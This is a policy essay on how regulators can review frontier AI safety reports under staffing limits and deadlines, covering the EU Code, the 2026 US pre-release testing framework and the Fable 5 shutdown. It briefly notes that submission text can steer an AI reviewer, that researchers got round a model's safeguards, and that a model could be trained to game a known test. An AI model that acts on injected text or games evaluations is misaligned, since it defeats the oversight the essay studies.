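Suppose companies spend 2,000 working days a year writing 100 submissions, at 20 days each. An agency has 1,000 reviewer days a year and needs ten for each submission, so it just keeps up. AI then cuts the writing time to two days per submission and the reading time to five, including the time needed to check the tool's work. In the same number of working days, companies could now write 1,000 submissions a year, but the agency could read only 200.

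| Submissions a year | Read in a year | Unread after one year | Unread after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 2,400 |

If companies spend as much time writing as before, they send 1,000 submissions, and the agency ends the first year with a four-year backlog. To keep up, it would have to cut its reading time to one day per submission. If companies still send only 100, the tool frees half the reviewers' time.

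Model reports are closer to the second case, because a company files them only for the models it has. The greater risk is that the reports get longer. If AI halves the time needed to read a page but reports become three times as long, each report takes 50 per cent longer to read. Consultation comments have no natural limit on number or length, so they could come much closer to the bottom row.

### Using a developer's model to review the developer

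The NRC regulates reactors, so it can use an OpenAI model without much conflict of interest, but an AI regulator that used one to review OpenAI's safety case would depend on the company under review. OpenAI could change or withdraw the model during the review, and if it had access to the agency's queries, it could see which parts of the case worried officials. OpenAI might also have used the same model to write the safety case, and the model could then miss the same problems when checking it. Even if the model's output were unbiased, the agency would struggle to prove that to OpenAI's competitors.

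Switching to a competitor's model creates a different problem, because the agency would put one developer's secrets into another's product. Running a model with publicly available weights on the agency's own computers avoids both problems, but the model may be less capable. The agency could also run two models from different developers and compare their answers. But Yu's four models disagreed so often that staff might spend much of their time settling the differences.

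Confidentiality also limits the choice of tools, because an agency may not be allowed to send a company's files to an outside service. The FDA runs Elsa in a secure government cloud and, according to RAPS, keeps it off the internet. This protects drug companies' data but makes it harder for the tool to check whether a study exists. EHN's *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains* lists limited internet access among Elsa's problems and says a lack of security clearances has hampered the agency's work with companies such as Anthropic. The NRC has compared models from OpenAI and Google using only public data, which avoids exposing confidential files but can't show how well the models handle them.

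Text in a submission can also influence the model that reads it, so a favourable summary is weak evidence that the submission is sound.

### Relying on the tools for high-stakes decisions

The best argument for using AI tools is that many agencies can't read every submission without them. An office that can review only a quarter of its model reports in depth would learn something from an AI reading of the rest, even an unreliable one. Human reviewers also get tired and have blind spots. Viger argues that an invented defeater (a reason to doubt the safety argument) is a fairly safe error because it creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each bad suggestion, but a reviewer who sees a list of twenty plausible doubts could still conclude that the search for problems is complete.

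Graydon and Lehman reply that thinking is the hard part of the work, and that automation makes it tempting to skip. An agency could approve an argument that nobody there understands. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agency staff must rigorously review what a model produces, and that agencies must design their procedures to ensure they do. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not ensure rigorous review if that person has only ten minutes and a confidently worded summary to work from.

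The tools therefore seem suited to adding to a reviewer's work but not yet to removing any of it. An AI tool could move Alder's report up the reading list because of the annex about web search, but it shouldn't be allowed to exempt a dangerous model from expert review. Reviewers should also write down their own doubts before they see an AI tool's output. This preserves doubts that only people would have found, and the practitioners in Viger's study found the tool they used especially useful as a check after a first pass.

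Before relying more heavily on a tool, an agency can plant known faults in old reports and count how many the tool finds. The test needs more than a few faults, because a tool that misses 14 per cent of faults would still find all 20 in a 20-fault test about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agency should also write new faults for each test, because published ones, including the 20 doubts about DeepMind's safety case, may be in the model's training data.

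## Deciding within a deadline and staying independent

A model may be ready for release before the agency finishes its review. For a small agency, the most important rule is therefore the default, which determines what happens to the model if the deadline passes without a decision.

### Three defaults

If the rule is approval before release, a company has to wait until the agency agrees. Drug regulators work this way, and so did Britain's offshore regulator after Piper Alpha. If the rule is release unless the agency objects, the company files its documents, waits for a fixed period and goes ahead if it hears nothing. In the United States, for example, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. If the rule is release with later checks, the company goes ahead at once and the agency reads the documents afterwards.

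| Default | If the review isn't finished | Who must prove what | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The model waits | The company must show that the model is safe enough | Useful and harmless models wait too |
| Release unless the agency objects | The model goes on sale | The agency must find grounds for an objection in time | The company gains by running down the clock |
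| Release with later checks | The model is already on sale | The agency must find a breach or a serious risk | Harm may come before the check |

The agency with 17 reviewers can read ten of a year's 40 model reports in depth. If every model needs an in-depth review and approval before it goes on sale, 30 will still be waiting at the end of the first year. If no reply counts as approval, those 30 will go on sale without an in-depth review. If checks come after release, all 40 will go on sale and the agency will examine ten of them.

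An approval rule also tends to weaken under pressure. If 30 companies complained about the queue, the agency would probably start approving models after a quick look. Under the objection rule, Alder could use up most of the review period by sending a disorganised report on day 1 and answering the official's question about web search on day 29. The agency can prevent this by starting the clock only when the file is complete and pausing it while waiting for the company to answer a question.

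Later checks are safest when a company can undo a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A small agency could sensibly require approval before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and use the objection rule for most others. These rules don't cover a model that stays in-house unless the law also applies them to internal use.

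### Where current rules and proposals fit

The EU model report falls under release with later checks, because a model goes ahead even if the company's justification is poor, unless the AI Office acts to stop it.

A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if the Office trusts the company and has an interim version. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the interim version must contain the justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, how the company decided to proceed, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to contain the test results or outside evaluators' reports. Alder could therefore sell the model for about three weeks while the Office had its conclusion but not its virology score or the annex about web search. The company must confirm its general safety framework earlier,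 at least two weeks before release.

The Code is stricter about later changes. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. It then has five business days to give the Office the update, so the change can be released before an official has read it.

The American framework is less demanding on paper. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the limited release, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before the later public release. The order also states that nothing in that part of it authorises compulsory licensing,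 so a company could formally release its model whatever the officials concluded.

In practice the government has a stronger tool, the threat of export controls. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by this threat, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing. A company under this arrangement may not know what it has to prove.

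Anthropic has proposed putting more in law. Its draft federal bill, published by Politico in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The standard of proof is demanding. If an official discovered that the version of Alder's model on sale scored 58, against a limit of 50, this would refute Alder's safety argument but would not show that a catastrophe was imminent. An approval rule would keep the model off the market, but under this standard it would probably stay on sale.

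Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, which rules about release don't cover. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from rules that suit its own practices, but that doesn't show whether the rules are good. A waiting period also needs a default outcome in case reviewers haven't finished when it ends.

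### What deadlines do to quality

The best-known evidence about review deadlines comes from the FDA. For decades the agency had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. A 1992 law gave it income from company fees but required it to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline, or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others.

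Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to see whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had become nearly 12 times less likely. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

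They then took 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% range |
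|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" safety warning on the label | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The withdrawal figure is the most alarming but the least precise. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials rushed the final stage, when they settle the warnings on the label and consult outside advisers. FDA staff had raised this worry in a 2003 government survey. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly and could not randomly assign drugs to deadlines.

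The FDA disputed the finding from the start. When Carpenter and two co-authors published an earlier study in 2008, the agency said it couldn't reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group is small and may contain unusually simple drugs that were quick to approve.

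In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later replied that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They said that after they corrected both, the link with safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so they had a side in the dispute, but their corrections could still be right.

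A separate study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), gives Carpenter's side some support. It looked at informal deadlines such as the end of a month or year. About 20 per cent of drug approvals came in surges before the December holidays, compared with about 8 per cent a month if approvals were spread evenly. Those drugs were associated with more adverse outcomes. Holidays don't affect how risky a drug is, so this result is harder to explain by difficult drugs taking longer, although regulators might still leave certain kinds of drug until December.

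Together, the studies give strong evidence that deadlines make decisions bunch together, and weaker evidence that the bunched decisions are worse. As Carpenter and colleagues accept, deadlines may also have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief based on the 2021 study, outlines two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly, or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. An AI agency could similarly recheck any model it cleared in the last few days of a review. Legislators should also avoid making the agency's budget depend on meeting every deadline.

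### What fits into 30 days

The time allowed for the American review was a compromise. The draft order in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The earlier estimate of 16 person-months to read one model report in depth covers four risk areas. The order covers only one, cyber capabilities, which would take four person-months under that estimate.

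| Length of review | Reviewers for four risk areas | Reviewers for cyber alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 35 | 9 |
| 30 days | 16 | 4 |
| 90 days | 6 | 2 |

Thirty days is far too short for a small agency to review everything, but four specialists could assess a company's argument about cyberattacks in that time. If two models arrived in the same month, the agency would need eight. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum. If a company allowed only ten days, the agency would need 12 specialists for one model instead of four. These figures don't include running new tests.

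The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns that the review may be too short to identify risks, and that major developers may decline to take part. The agency could require its reviewers to list their unresolved doubts by day 20. This would give the company ten days to answer and let senior officials learn of serious problems before the last day.

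### The American events of 2026

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, examine their models before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also gave it versions with reduced safeguards and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The centre had good access, although it had no power to demand it. Transformer reports that later that month the department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

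The order of 2 June gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework for sharing models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. It reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

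The department acted through a private letter to the company, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* argues that the evidence concerned a narrow weakness that was more useful to defenders than to attackers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed senior White House official defending the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

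On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

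The technical finding that started the affair came from another company, not the government's testers. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the centre's results apparently had little influence, and that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and officials. The centre's head held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards, so the centre may have had more influence on the terms for restoring access. Outsiders can't check this because the government negotiated those terms privately.

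An agency that believes attackers are about to misuse a model may have to act before it finishes a review. But it can publish its reasons afterwards, with the dangerous details removed, so the next company would know what to avoid. The Atlantic Council wants the administration to set up a clear public process and Congress to then make it permanent.

The government instead became more secretive. In June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials had finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published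 it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

In the autumn, the White House asked officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, which cited two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

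The centre needed more influence in June, but access to the president is useful only if its findings arrive unaltered. The centre could protect them by signing and dating each technical finding before political officials make a decision. Officials could still overrule a finding, but they would have to write down why.

### Reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities and promises to protect companies' confidential information. This secrecy is easy to justify, because a detailed test could help attackers, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to get a reassuring score. A Semafor columnist, not an official source, adds that seeing models early could help the government with cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway.

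Critics mostly accept secrecy about dangerous details. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or failed because of its safety or because of the company's connections in government.

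The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside assessors would take up some of the 30 days, although the centres the Federation names already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

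The critics have the better case on the criteria, because agencies can publish them without revealing the specific test questions. The order also allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, so secrecy may keep the public from seeing information that the companies under review already have.

### Signs of a real review

People outside an agency can't repeat its work, but they can look for signs that it did some.

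| Sign | Good evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Requests that name a test, a model version or a number, with follow-ups | Long lists of queries about format |
| Cases returned | Companies withdraw cases or resubmit them with new evidence | Returns for missing signatures |
| Conditions set | A limit tied to a stated risk, with a date and a way to check it | A promise to "coordinate" |
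| Decisions changed | A company delays a release or adds a safeguard because of the review | Changes that the company had already planned |
| Reasons published | The evidence that persuaded the agency, and the doubts that remain | A statement that the review was thorough |

No single sign is enough to judge a regulator's review. Britain's offshore regulator refused no safety cases, but it sent hundreds of formal queries and one case was withdrawn after it objected, which shows that its review was more than a formality. The European Commission's second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is also a good sign, although it hasn't yet led to a decision. In the American case, the public knows some of the conditions Anthropic accepted but not how anyone will check them.

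A record of no returned submissions also means little when an agency has done few reviews. If a careful agency returned 4 per cent of submissions, the FDA's rate for incomplete drug applications, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance (0.96⁴⁰) that it had returned none after 40 reviews. After 100 reviews, the chance would be about 2 per cent, and an unbroken run of approvals would start to look suspicious.

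Changed decisions are the hardest sign to see from outside. The EU Code requires companies to describe in each model report how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders' input informed that decision. The AI Office could publish a yearly count of the releases that companies delayed or changed because of such input, without naming them.

An agency that doesn't publish the reasons for its decisions could still publish the dates on which it received and cleared each model. If most clearances came in the last two days of the review period, outsiders would have grounds to ask whether reviewers had finished their work or run out of time.
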